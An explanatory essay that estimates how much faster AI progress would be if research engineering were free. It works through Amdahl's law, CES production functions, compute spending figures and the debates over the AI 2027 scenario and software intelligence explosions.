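# How Much Faster AI Would Progress If Research Engineering Were Free

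## What free engineering would mean for AI progress

Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind improve their models through scientific research and heavy software work. Three inputs to this research are scarce. Research engineering is writing, debugging, running and optimizing the code for experiments and training runs. Research judgment, which many in the field call research taste, is skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Experiment compute is the computing power a company spends on testing ideas, rather than on training the models it releases or serving customers. AI systems already do much of the coding at these companies but far less of the work of choosing experiments. The question is how much faster AI would progress if engineering took no time and cost nothing, while judgment and experiment compute stayed the same.

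### One idea, from hunch to training run

A language model uses a mechanism called attention to weigh earlier words when it produces the next one. A researcher might propose sparse attention, which saves computation by using only some of those words. Deciding whether the change is worth trying takes research judgment, and so does designing the test, which involves choosing how large a model to train, what to compare it with, and what result would count as success. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. Six stressed how much depends on this planning, though it seems to take up little dedicated time.

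The coding takes much longer. One of Owen's interviewees had spent about a month implementing variants of sparse attention from the literature. Another expected around five rounds of debugging for a complicated method, and guessed that debugging, broadly defined, took 70% of coding time.

Once the code works, running it takes chips that other teams also want. Deciding whose experiment goes first takes judgment. Submitting the jobs and watching for crashes is engineering, and it is tedious at large scale. One interviewee kept a spreadsheet by hand to organize training jobs. The runs use experiment compute, usually on small models at first because they need less of it.

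If the sparse version does worse than the original, the researcher has to work out whether the idea is bad or the code has a bug that raises no error message. A researcher who guesses wrong abandons a good idea or wastes another week. Finding out often takes another hypothesis, another patch and another run, which amounts to a small research cycle inside the larger one.

If the small runs look promising, the team repeats them on larger models, which takes a lot of compute, because a method that helps small models may not help large ones. Engineers then rewrite the prototype to run efficiently across thousands of chips, and the team adds the method to the recipe for the next big training run.

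The line between engineering and research judgment is blurry in places. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, splits the work between research scientists, who form hypotheses and interpret unexpected results, and research engineers, who write code, fix bugs and build datasets. But it also lists "analyzing results" as an engineer's task. Interpreting a result takes the same skill as choosing the experiment, so it belongs with research judgment. Counting it as engineering gives a larger estimate of what free engineering could save.

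### Better methods and bigger runs

If the idea in this example works, it contributes to algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that produce a more capable model with the same training compute. Training compute is the computing power used in the run that produces a released model. Overall AI progress, the growth in what models can do, comes from both better methods and larger training runs.

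*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one such measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-5 shows why it helps to distinguish better methods from greater scale. OpenAI had increased training compute around 100 times with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, so any gains over GPT-4.5 must have come from something other than a larger training run.

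Faster engineering would improve AI mainly by letting a company test more ideas for better methods. It would have less effect on the size of training runs, which depends on how many chips the company can buy and power. Good engineers do help with large runs, though, by keeping them from crashing and getting more useful work out of each chip.

Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. For methods, they cite a 2024 estimate of a threefold yearly gain in pretraining (the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text) and a 2026 estimate of a tenfold yearly gain for the whole development process. If methods and compute simply multiply each other, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would speed up overall AI progress by a factor of about 1.4 using the threefold estimate and about 1.6 using the tenfold one.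 These factors may be too high, because Cunningham and colleagues also discuss evidence that many better methods help mostly at large scale. In that case, new methods would need growing training runs to deliver their full benefit.

### The hypothetical, stated exactly

If engineering were free, researchers would immediately have any code they could specify, without bugs and as well optimized as skilled engineers could make it. Launching and monitoring jobs would take no one's time. The laboratory would have the same chips and the same researchers, who would be no better at choosing experiments. Money saved on engineers' pay would not go toward more chips, because that would also change the amount of compute available for experiments. Better code may still let the laboratory run more experiments on each chip, since optimizing code is part of engineering.

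The closest real equivalent to free engineering would be an automated coder, an AI system able to do all of a frontier AI company's coding without human help. Unlike free engineering, it would need chips to run on. Three of Owen's interviewees thought that if automating research took a lot of compute, laboratories might prefer to spend spare compute on experiments and scaling. OpenAI already faces this trade-off. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference, meaning the running of AI models that write code for its own staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not publish the share itself, so the amount diverted from experiments could be large or still small.

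In a real laboratory, free engineering might also weaken researchers' judgment, which the hypothetical assumes would stay the same. One of Owen's interviewees argued that when researchers write the code for something new, they see every decision that goes into it, and that they need this knowledge later to understand why a result came out wrong. If that is right, researchers who never touch the code may slowly get worse at interpreting experiments.

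### Three meanings of "held back by engineering"

The "share" of AI progress that engineering holds back can mean different things. Suppose one idea takes 20 working days from first hunch to conclusion: 2 days to choose and plan, 8 to code and debug, 7 to wait for chips and run the test, and 3 to read the results.

One meaning is engineering's share of the critical path, the chain of steps that each have to finish before the next can start. With no overlap between steps, that is 8 days in 20, or 40%. But researchers often overlap their work. If half of the code gets written while the chips are still busy with an earlier test, the idea takes 16 days, with only 4 spent waiting for code. Engineering's share of the critical path falls to 25%, although the engineers have worked the same number of hours. A survey of how staff spend their time therefore can't measure this share. This matters for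 interpreting Owen's interviews. One person said that an AI able to implement well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time, and another thought that it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Both were estimating work saved on their own projects, not how much sooner a laboratory's results would arrive.

An economist would more likely ask for the elasticity of progress to engineering, the percentage change in progress when engineering rises by one percent. With an elasticity of 0.3, 10% more engineering yields about 3% more progress. But an elasticity describes the effect of small changes, and free engineering would be an unlimited increase. If the elasticity stayed at 0.3, a fixed stock of chips would yield unlimited progress. Presumably the elasticity falls as engineering becomes abundant, at a rate that depends on how well extra labor can substitute for compute.

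What the hypothetical asks about most directly is the share of total time saved if engineering were free. Write S for the speed-up, the factor by which the rate of progress rises. Progress that used to take a year then takes 1/S years, and the share of time saved is

1 − 1/S.

A speed-up of 2 therefore means that engineering accounts for half of the time. A speed-up of 1.25 corresponds to a fifth, and a speed-up of 10 to nine tenths. The same formula works for algorithmic progress and for overall AI progress, but the two give different values of S, so a speed-up figure is ambiguous unless it is clear which rate it refers to.

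In the version of the example without overlap, free engineering cuts 20 days to 12. S is about 1.67 and the saving is 40%, the same as the critical-path share. The two match only if the other steps take as long as before. Amdahl's law describes this case, in which speeding up one part of a process cannot save more than the time that part took. In a real laboratory, the other steps would take more or less time than before. If every team got its code instantly, they would all reach the chips sooner and the queue would grow. If the 7 days of waiting and running became 11, the saving would shrink to 20%. If better-optimized code instead cut those 7 days to 4, the saving would rise to 55%.

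### Where the money goes

No frontier company publishes engineering's share in any of these senses. Spending is the closest public substitute, and using it has some theoretical support. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's share of the budget equals the elasticity of research effort to that input, provided the company chooses its inputs to minimize cost and doubling every input doubles research effort.

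Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only around 10% going to the final training runs of released models. The total comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter. Epoch also guessed that one research item covered two years of costs. To get the cost of the final runs, Epoch estimated each model's cost separately and added them up. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days.

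One company's spending in one year may not be typical. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, did the same analysis for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their compute spending when they went public. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, had better data on a smaller project. They counted the chip-hours that went into Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

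| Developer | Period or project | Total development compute | Share for final training runs | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | Denain and Wu |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | Denain and Wu |
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 | 8.34 million chip-hours | 17.8% | Morrison and colleagues |

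The remainder also pays for synthetic training data and for models that companies never release, so not all of it is experiment compute in the strict sense. Denain and Wu point out that dollars also overstate how much computing the experiments do, because chips sit idle between runs, during debugging and after failed jobs. Some of the experiment bill therefore comes from imperfect engineering. The Olmo figures suggest that most of the bill pays for testing candidate recipes. Morrison and colleagues found that development took 68.5% of the chip-hours in pretraining but 97.5% in the stage where the team tried out mixtures of training data, which had many candidate recipes and a final run that used little compute.

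Newer figures don't make this split. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the company's October 2026 share prospectus that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use of its models. How much of that went to experiments is unknown.

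The best public numbers on staff costs are old. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that research and development staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four models between GPT-3 and Google's Gemini Ultra, including equity pay. Those percentages cover researchers and managers as well as engineers, so engineering's share was lower. They also assume that the total compute for developing a model was between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, whereas the 2024 estimate for OpenAI implies about ten times. Replacing the middle of the paper's range with that multiple, while holding pay constant, reduces a staff share of one third to about a tenth. Pay and headcount have changed since, so a tenth is not an estimate for 2026, but the calculation shows that the old percentages only weakly support a large elasticity for engineering.

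Forecasters fall roughly into two camps on what free engineering would lead to. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, some participants expected AI to take over a growing fraction of research, with each gain in productivity helping to clear the next obstacle, until output multiplied many times over. Others reasoned from Amdahl's law that even if AI automates coding and running experiments, progress will be limited by whatever remains, such as inventing new research programs or obtaining enough compute. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle this in advance, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. Optimists see rapid automation of coding as a sign that AI will take over the rest of research, while skeptics can answer that coding is unusually easy to specify and check, so success there is weak evidence about other research tasks.

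## Amdahl's law applied to the AI research cycle

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, stated his law for machines with many processors. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, an essay on how far AI can speed up skilled work, traces it to a four-page paper of 1967. To apply it to research, write s for the share of total time that the accelerated step takes and k for the factor by which it speeds up. The whole process then speeds up by

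S = 1/((1 − s) + s/k).

Here 1 − s is the time that doesn't change, and s/k is the time the faster step now takes. As k grows without limit, s/k approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − s).

### A worked cycle

Suppose a team spends 40% of each research cycle on engineering (coding and debugging), 20% on thinking (choosing the experiment and interpreting the result) and 40% on waiting for runs. If AI makes the engineering four times faster, a cycle that took 100 hours takes 70, and S is 1.43. If engineering is free, the cycle takes 60 hours, only 10 fewer than with the fourfold speedup, and S is 1.67, as in the earlier 20-day example.

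| Engineering's share of the cycle | Engineering 4 times faster | Engineering 10 times faster | Free engineering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.18 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.43 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.82 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 2.50 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

Under this law, free engineering produces a large speed-up only if engineering takes up most of the cycle. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to chip design, using a tool that drafts candidate designs 20 times faster in a process where drafting takes 20% of the time. The whole process becomes 1.235 times faster, and even instant drafting would make it only 1.25 times faster. The 20% share and the 40% used here are both assumptions chosen to illustrate the formula.

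The share s has to describe the cycle before the speed-up. Once engineering is four times faster, it takes 10 hours out of 70, or 14%. Someone who surveyed the team then would calculate that free engineering could speed up research by 1.17 times, which is correct for the remaining gain but far too low for the total gain over the original cycle. Because AI already writes much of the code at frontier companies, a time share measured in 2026 will understate how much engineering held back research a few years earlier.

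S in this example also measures only the speed of a research cycle. If algorithmic progress sped up by the same factor of 1.67, overall AI progress would be about 1.3 or 1.4 times as fast, based on the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collected for methods and training compute.

### Newman's case against AI 2027

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the reasoning behind the scenario's final stage. It estimates how long people would need, without AI help or extra compute, to get from a "superhuman coder" to an AI far better than any person at every cognitive task. The median guesses for the steps add up to more than a century. In the scenario these steps take nine months, because AI speeds up algorithmic progress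 by a factor of 5 at first and eventually by more than 1,000.

Steve Newman, who later co-wrote the Georgetown workshop report, found such factors hard to believe. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), he argued that they require nearly every detail of the research process to speed up. AI research includes cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and informally checking how a model behaves, and some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest. In his experience, Amdahl's law often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast.

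He gave an example in the discussion under the post. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but is little or no help with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster, no matter how good AI gets at the other 190.

A ceiling of 100 is a serious problem for the later stages of AI 2027, but not for the fivefold speed-up that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect from a superhuman coder. The work that AI can't speed up would have to be a fifth of the total to limit progress to a factor of 5. Free engineering, though, leaves much more than a few overlooked tasks, because thinking and waiting for runs take up 60% of the illustrative cycle.

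The scenario had already addressed this objection with the example of an AI that is superb at choosing experiments and poor at implementing them. Even if implementation took half of researchers' time and got no faster, better choices could more than double the rate of progress. Newman replied that this treats progress as the product of two factors, whereas research has many parts and strength in one can't always make up for weakness in another. The example also doesn't support the case for free engineering, because free engineering wouldn't improve the choice of experiments.

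Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who later co-wrote the workshop report, had a more effective reply. He pointed out that the scenario's milestones refer to an AI's weakest relevant skill, so a "superhuman AI researcher" has to match the best people at whatever task would otherwise hold research up. One of the scenario's authors relaxed this by allowing the AI to be slightly worse at a few activities. By definition, the AI also works 30 times faster than people. In Newman's example, even the ten stubborn activities would then go 30 times faster, which raises the ceiling from 100 to 3,000.

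Newman accepted this. In a follow-up, he withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, and said he might instead expect the milestones to take longer to reach, because an AI with no weak spots is harder to build than one that is excellent at most things. He still found the very large speed-ups hard to believe, though he said his intuition might be wrong and he had no strong evidence. He remained unsure how quickly AI would improve at messy tasks whose results are hard to check, and whether such speed-ups were possible with roughly fixed supplies of compute, human-made data and expert help. He also wanted someone to write down everything that goes into making a new model, because his doubts were partly about activities that nobody had listed.

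His concession matters less for free engineering than for the rest of the scenario. The superhuman coder only has to beat people at engineering, so thinking can continue at human speed and experiments can take as long as they do now. One commenter who defended AI 2027 agreed that uneven automation applies at this stage but doubted that it would change the overall forecast much. The commenter also argued that once AI can do all the human work, any remaining limit must come from compute. A billion fast copies of each of the world's best mathematicians would presumably speed up pure mathematics enormously because mathematicians can work without experiments, whereas AI researchers need chips to test their ideas.

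### Doing different work

Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that a hundredfold speed-up in coding would speed up research by much less. Their estimate of a fivefold research speed-up depends on researchers changing what they do once coding is that fast.

If research engineering were free, a company could divide its chips differently. Today it spreads them over several projects, partly because a single team would leave them idle while it wrote code. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that giving the most important team all of the compute, instead of a fifth, would make that team about 1.5 times faster today. They think the same change would make it about five times faster with a superhuman coder, because the team could start each experiment soon after the previous one finished.

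The illustrative cycle matches their estimate for today but not their estimate for the future. If five times the chips make runs five times faster, which is optimistic, waiting falls from 40 hours to 8 and the cycle from 100 hours to 68, a speed-up of 1.47. With free engineering, the same extra chips cut the cycle from 60 hours to 28, a speed-up of 2.1. The 20 hours of thinking prevent a fivefold gain. To get close to that, the team would also need to spend very little time thinking, or do most of it while experiments were running.

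Computer scientists had a similar argument decades ago. In 1988 John Gustafson pointed out that people who get a bigger computer rarely use it to solve the same problem faster. They solve a bigger problem in the same time. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, considers both laws in connection with AI agents. Gustafson's law takes p, the share of time spent on the faster step after the change, and gives the amount of work done in a fixed period as

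(1 − p) + pk

times the old amount. If a team still spends 40% of its week on engineering, with tools that are four times faster, it does 0.6 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 times as much work, measured in the hours that the old tools would have required. Amdahl's law gives 1.43 for the same tools.

Both figures are arithmetically correct, but they measure different things. The extra work in Gustafson's figure is all engineering, such as more careful tests, better monitoring, or experiments that vary several things at once. The team is 2.2 times as productive if the extra code is as useful as the old code. If the extra code is useless, the team should finish the original work sooner, for a 1.43-fold speedup. Gustafson's formula also has no upper limit, so free engineering would give infinite output. That can't be right as a measure of progress, because extra engineering loses value when the ideas and the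 chips stay the same. Company figures on how much code AI writes have the same weakness, since they measure the volume of engineering but not its value.

### When the law binds and when it misleads

Amdahl's law is accurate when a project is a fixed series of steps done one after another, and speeding up one step doesn't change how long the others take. Parts of AI research come close to this. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that training runs can take three months or more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that researchers may need a long time to find out whether a change to an algorithm improved the model, a delay that tests of AI agents' research skills don't capture. Faster coding does little to shorten either wait. Chan and colleagues mention ways around long runs, such as repeatedly improving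 a model after its main training, but they have no direct evidence of how much these can help.

Human judgment can act as a fixed step too. In Liang's model, a task consists of many small decisions, and a certain fraction of them are new to the AI agent and need a person. Better agents reduce the human effort per decision, but as long as that fraction stays above zero, total human effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task. This result depends on the model's assumptions, including that bigger projects contain the same fraction of new decisions. It might not hold for a laboratory that used its agents mainly to repeat a known kind of experiment at greater scale.

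Amdahl's law can greatly understate the speed-up when a team can replace slow steps with faster ones. Suppose a laboratory divides its time equally between designing training methods, which need long runs, and building scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. If AI makes scaffold-building 30 times faster and does nothing for training methods, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.9. But if the two kinds of research are interchangeable, the laboratory can put everyone on scaffolds and progress up to 30 times faster. In practice, the best ideas for scaffolds would start to run out, and better scaffolds can't replace every improvement in training. The speed-up would probably be somewhere between 1.9 and 30, and would depend on how quickly those ideas ran out.

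Skipping steps also raises the speedup above the ceiling. If free engineering lets a team avoid half of its waiting time, perhaps by catching faulty experiments before they run, the cycle falls to 40 hours and S rises to 2.5. But if steps overlap, a calculation based on engineers' working hours overestimates the speedup.

Some people argue for large speed-ups by considering how much progress would slow if researchers were fewer or slower. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines a company with the same total compute as today's laboratories but fewer researchers and much less time to work. Anyone who expects that company to make far less progress should also expect many fast automated researchers to make far more. Chan and colleagues use a similar comparison, with a tenth as many researchers as today or researchers working at a tenth of the speed.

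The inference doesn't work under Amdahl's law. In the illustrative cycle, making engineering ten times slower lengthens the cycle from 100 hours to 460, while making it ten times faster shortens it only to 64. A person can consistently believe that slow engineers would be a disaster and very fast ones only a modest help. The inference is stronger if companies adapt. A laboratory with slow engineers would write less code and plan each experiment more carefully, so it would lose less than the formula implies, while one with fast engineers would find new uses for code and gain more. Both papers also concern the automation of all research, including judgment, so even if they are right, the gain from free engineering alone would be smaller.

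### Why thousands of agents are not one fast engineer

Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman coder as a system that lets a company run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. Multiplying the two gives 900 times the labor, but speed and numbers aren't interchangeable. An engineer working 900 times faster would finish an eight-day coding job in about four minutes, while 900 engineers at normal speed would first have to divide up the job, and much of it might not be divisible.

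Trammell's essay for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), explains why research is especially hard to scale by adding researchers. Twice as many factories can make twice as many goods by repeating the same work, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm produce little more than one team would. Extra researchers help only if they can work on different useful things at the same time and then combine the results.

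Experiments limit the speedup because each one may depend on the result of the last. Suppose a team has to fix five bugs, each of which shows up only after the previous one is fixed, and each test takes two hours. If there are four plausible fixes for each bug, agents can try all four at once and finish in ten hours with 20 tests. More agents won't make this faster. To finish in two hours, they would have to guess the possible fixes for all five bugs in advance and test every combination, which takes 1,024 tests. That would save eight hours but use about 50 times as much compute, which free engineering doesn't supply.

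Coordination is the other limit Trammell describes. A million agents need a million distinct plans and need to learn from each other's results. Copies of one model tend to share blind spots, which makes duplicated work more likely. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Kokotajlo and Lifland include the same problem in their estimate as a factor that could slow research by up to a fifth.

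On the other hand, AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything its predecessor knew, and agents can share code and experiment records without months of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work at once. He is more concerned about the period after full automation, when the number of agents could keep growing. If methods for coordinating them improve as fast as their numbers grow, coordination limits have no effect. If the methods improve more slowly, an explosion in AI progress would come later, or might not come at all.

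Free engineering would need little coordination, because laboratories already have many separate experiments to code. A company with 300 planned experiments can give each one its own agent, and the agents hardly need to communicate. Limits on coordination would matter more for a single urgent job, such as finding out why the main training run keeps failing. Cheap agents are therefore a better substitute for free engineering across a whole laboratory than on one project that everyone else is waiting for.

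Nobody has measured these limits well. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. That would show at what group size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise the limit.

### How the workshop divided over bottlenecks

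Toner and colleagues found that the two camps at the July 2025 workshop often failed to address each other's arguments because they expected automation to proceed in different ways.

In Amdahl's terms, much of the disagreement was about the share of research that AI can't speed up. People who expected an explosion in AI progress thought this share would keep shrinking, and skeptics thought it would stop shrinking while people still had important work to do. A third possibility is what Toner and colleagues call the expanding pie, in which researchers keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of human work. AI research might still go very fast in that case, but people would remain central to it. A fourth possibility is a "fizzle", in which AI automates more and more of the research but capabilities still level off because the research yields too little to keep the process going.

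AI models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. A skeptic could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence. An optimist could blame poor software tools and expect performance to jump once someone fixed them. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether researchers keep taking on new, hard-to-automate tasks as AI takes over the old ones. If they do, that would be evidence for the expanding pie.

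Assuming that only engineering becomes free rules out the explosion, which would require AI to take over judgment as well. The expanding pie remains possible, because researchers who no longer write code could spend their time on work they currently neglect. Their extra time would be most valuable if it let them learn more from each experiment. The workshop also listed compute as a possible bottleneck. A better model can take over a human task, but it still needs chips to run experiments, so it can relieve a shortage of compute only by finding ways to use less.

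## Whether more labor can make up for fixed compute

Amdahl's law treats the hours a team spends waiting for chips as fixed. But a team with plenty of labor and few chips can design smaller tests, tune the code that runs them, or study old results before starting new runs. How much that helps depends on how easily labor replaces compute, which economists describe with a standard formula.

### The CES formula and its ceilings

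The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function gives the output from two inputs:

Y = (aL^r + (1 − a)K^r)^(1/r).

Here Y is the rate of algorithmic progress, L is research labor and K is experiment compute, each measured relative to its value today, so all three start at 1. The weight a is the elasticity of progress with respect to labor at that starting point. The exponent r determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r), so labor and compute are complements when r is negative and substitutes when r is positive.

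With r = −1 and compute fixed, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, where a is the time share and L is the factor by which labor speeds up. Amdahl's law is therefore the CES case with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. As r approaches 0, the formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = L^a K^(1−a), in which every doubling of labor multiplies progress by the same factor.

The table holds compute fixed and sets a = 0.5.

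| Research labor | r = −0.4 | r = −0.2 | Cobb-Douglas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times today's | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

When r is negative, L^r shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, leaving only the compute term, so Y approaches a ceiling of (1 − a)^(1/r). Each addition of labor helps less than the one before. With r = −0.4, quadrupling labor lowers the elasticity of progress to labor from 0.5 to 0.36.

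With four times the labor, the three versions differ by about 10%, and nobody can measure a laboratory's rate of progress that precisely. Uncertainty about a makes them even harder to distinguish. A Cobb-Douglas function with a = 0.43 also gives 1.8 for four times the labor, so a company that observed that gain could have a ceiling of 5.7 or no ceiling. The small gains from AI tools so far are not enough to determine which version is right.

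L stands for all research labor, including judgment, so free engineering would have a smaller effect than the bottom row suggests. In the illustrative cycle from the previous section, a team spends 40 hours on engineering and 20 on thinking. If engineering can't replace any of the thinking, making it free cuts labor per cycle from 60 hours to 20, equivalent to tripling L. Progress then speeds up by a factor of 1.6 with r = −0.4 and 1.7 under Cobb-Douglas. Even if engineering took nine tenths of the labor, making it free would only multiply L by ten and speed up progress by a factor of 2.4 to 3.2. So the value of r matters much less for free engineering than for automating all research, unless abundant engineering can also replace judgment, perhaps by letting a team run every plausible analysis instead of choosing one.

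### An argument from factories

Most of the debate about r concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms at an accelerating rate without additional hardware. Epoch AI argued that a shortage of compute could stop one early. It conceded that nobody had a good estimate of r for AI research, but pointed out that inputs in other parts of the economy are often complements. For example, the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing was about 0.7, which corresponds to an r of about −0.4. Epoch argued that if r were that low in AI research, an explosion would end before algorithms became ten times as efficient.

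Tom Davidson responded to Epoch's argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. He couldn't tell exactly how Epoch had derived its limit, so he reconstructed the argument using a CES function with a = 0.5 and got a ceiling of about six times today's pace. He had heard that economists' estimates of r range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

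In some of his replies, Davidson argues that factory data are weak evidence about AI research. Economists typically estimate r from cases in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, while automated research could change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the CES form over such a range, and economists use it largely because it is mathematically convenient. Estimates of r also tend to be higher over longer periods. He cites the economist Charles Jones's hypothesis that a sudden increase in labor runs into a shortage of equipment at first, but that over the years firms invent ways of working that suit the new mix. Fast AI researchers might make that adjustment in days or weeks.

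This last reply only partly applies to free engineering. A laboratory whose code cost nothing would certainly reorganize, but people would make those decisions at human speed. They might need months to learn which experiments had become worthwhile.

Davidson also objects that factory estimates measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. Much of that gain would presumably come from better research judgment, which free engineering would not improve. His point about speed does apply to free engineering, because it would produce code instantly, as an infinitely fast worker would.

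Davidson also objects that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. A skeptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, meaning tests not much smaller than the largest training runs, and that these need more compute as the largest runs grow. Davidson doubts that only these experiments count. He argues that over the past decade training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. A reader pointed out that the number might not have fallen within a single company. A laboratory that raised its spending a hundredfold could still put half of it into 500 experiments at a thousandth of the scale of its main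 run. Davidson thought that the largest runs had taken up a growing fraction of laboratories' compute, but he wasn't confident.

Davidson finds it hard to believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up algorithmic progress by less than a factor of 10, and somewhat hard to believe that they would speed it up by less than a factor of 30. Working backward from those ceilings, he concludes that r is probably between −0.2 and 0. His range for r therefore mostly reflects his intuition about the ceiling, so it isn't separate evidence for a high one. His reasons for the intuition include better ideas and experimental designs, which free engineering wouldn't provide, and smaller experiments and more efficient code, which it would partly provide.

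Davidson's last reply, which he ranks among the most important, is that some ways of improving AI don't need compute-heavy experiments. A lab short of compute could move its staff to those, as in the earlier example of scaffolds. A CES function fitted to today's mix of projects wouldn't account for this shift, so it would give too low a ceiling.

Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, defined as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in under a year without more hardware. Davidson thinks choosing between r = −0.2 and r = 0 makes little difference until labor has grown by several orders of magnitude. That is true for a tenfold increase in labor, but for a thousandfold increase the formula gives a speed-up of 10 with r = −0.2 and 32 with r = 0.

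### Bob, the only researcher

Ryan Greenblatt criticized how both sides used the formula. Suppose a company has today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who is as able as the median employee of an AI company but thinks a tenth as fast. Someone in Bob's world could also assume r = −0.4 and a = 0.5, and conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress by only a small factor (Greenblatt says about 4, and the formula gives 5.7). But today's companies already make progress far more than six times faster than Bob would. Someone could make the same mistake about compute, concluding that modern chips would make a company whose only computer was a man with an abacus only about six times faster.

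Davidson replied that a = 0.5 would be wrong in Bob's world. Bob can't use all the chips he already has, so his company would pay a lot for a second researcher and almost nothing for more compute. Today a company can pay for both, which suggests that neither input is yet a hard limit.

A calculation supports Davidson. If today's companies have 10,000 times as much research labor as Bob, and r = −0.4 and a = 0.5 describe their situation correctly, then on the same curve Bob is about 1,900 times slower than they are. Unlimited labor would then speed up his work more than 10,000-fold. So the speedup from extra labor can have a low limit for today's companies and a very high one for Bob. The Bob example shows that a has to be estimated from evidence about the present, which is a weaker conclusion than Greenblatt wanted.

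Greenblatt's better argument comes from the history of the field. He estimates that the compute available for AI experiments grew by a factor of around 100 million in the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, while labor working on frontier AI grew by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. If the two inputs are about equally important now and r is −0.4, the formula gives labor an elasticity of only 0.01 to 0.025 in 2012, so 10% more researchers would have raised the rate of progress by at most 0.25%. Greenblatt thinks that extra labor would clearly have helped even when compute was much scarcer than today. With r = −0.2, the elasticity for 2012 is around 0.1, which is easier to accept.

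Davidson found this compelling and moved further toward values of r above −0.2, at least for the simple formula. He then suggested that a skeptic should define K as the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. If each experiment uses 1% of the compute of the largest training run, the number a laboratory can run depends on the ratio of its total compute to the size of that run. Both have grown enormously, so the ratio may have changed little since 2012, and r = −0.4 no longer implies anything strange about the past.

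Parker Whitfill, an economist who later tried to estimate r, had a different objection. Compute became far cheaper relative to labor over those years, so companies would have bought much more of it per researcher even if the two were complements, as long as they weren't perfect complements. To tell how substitutable the two inputs are, we need to know their prices as well as how much each grew.

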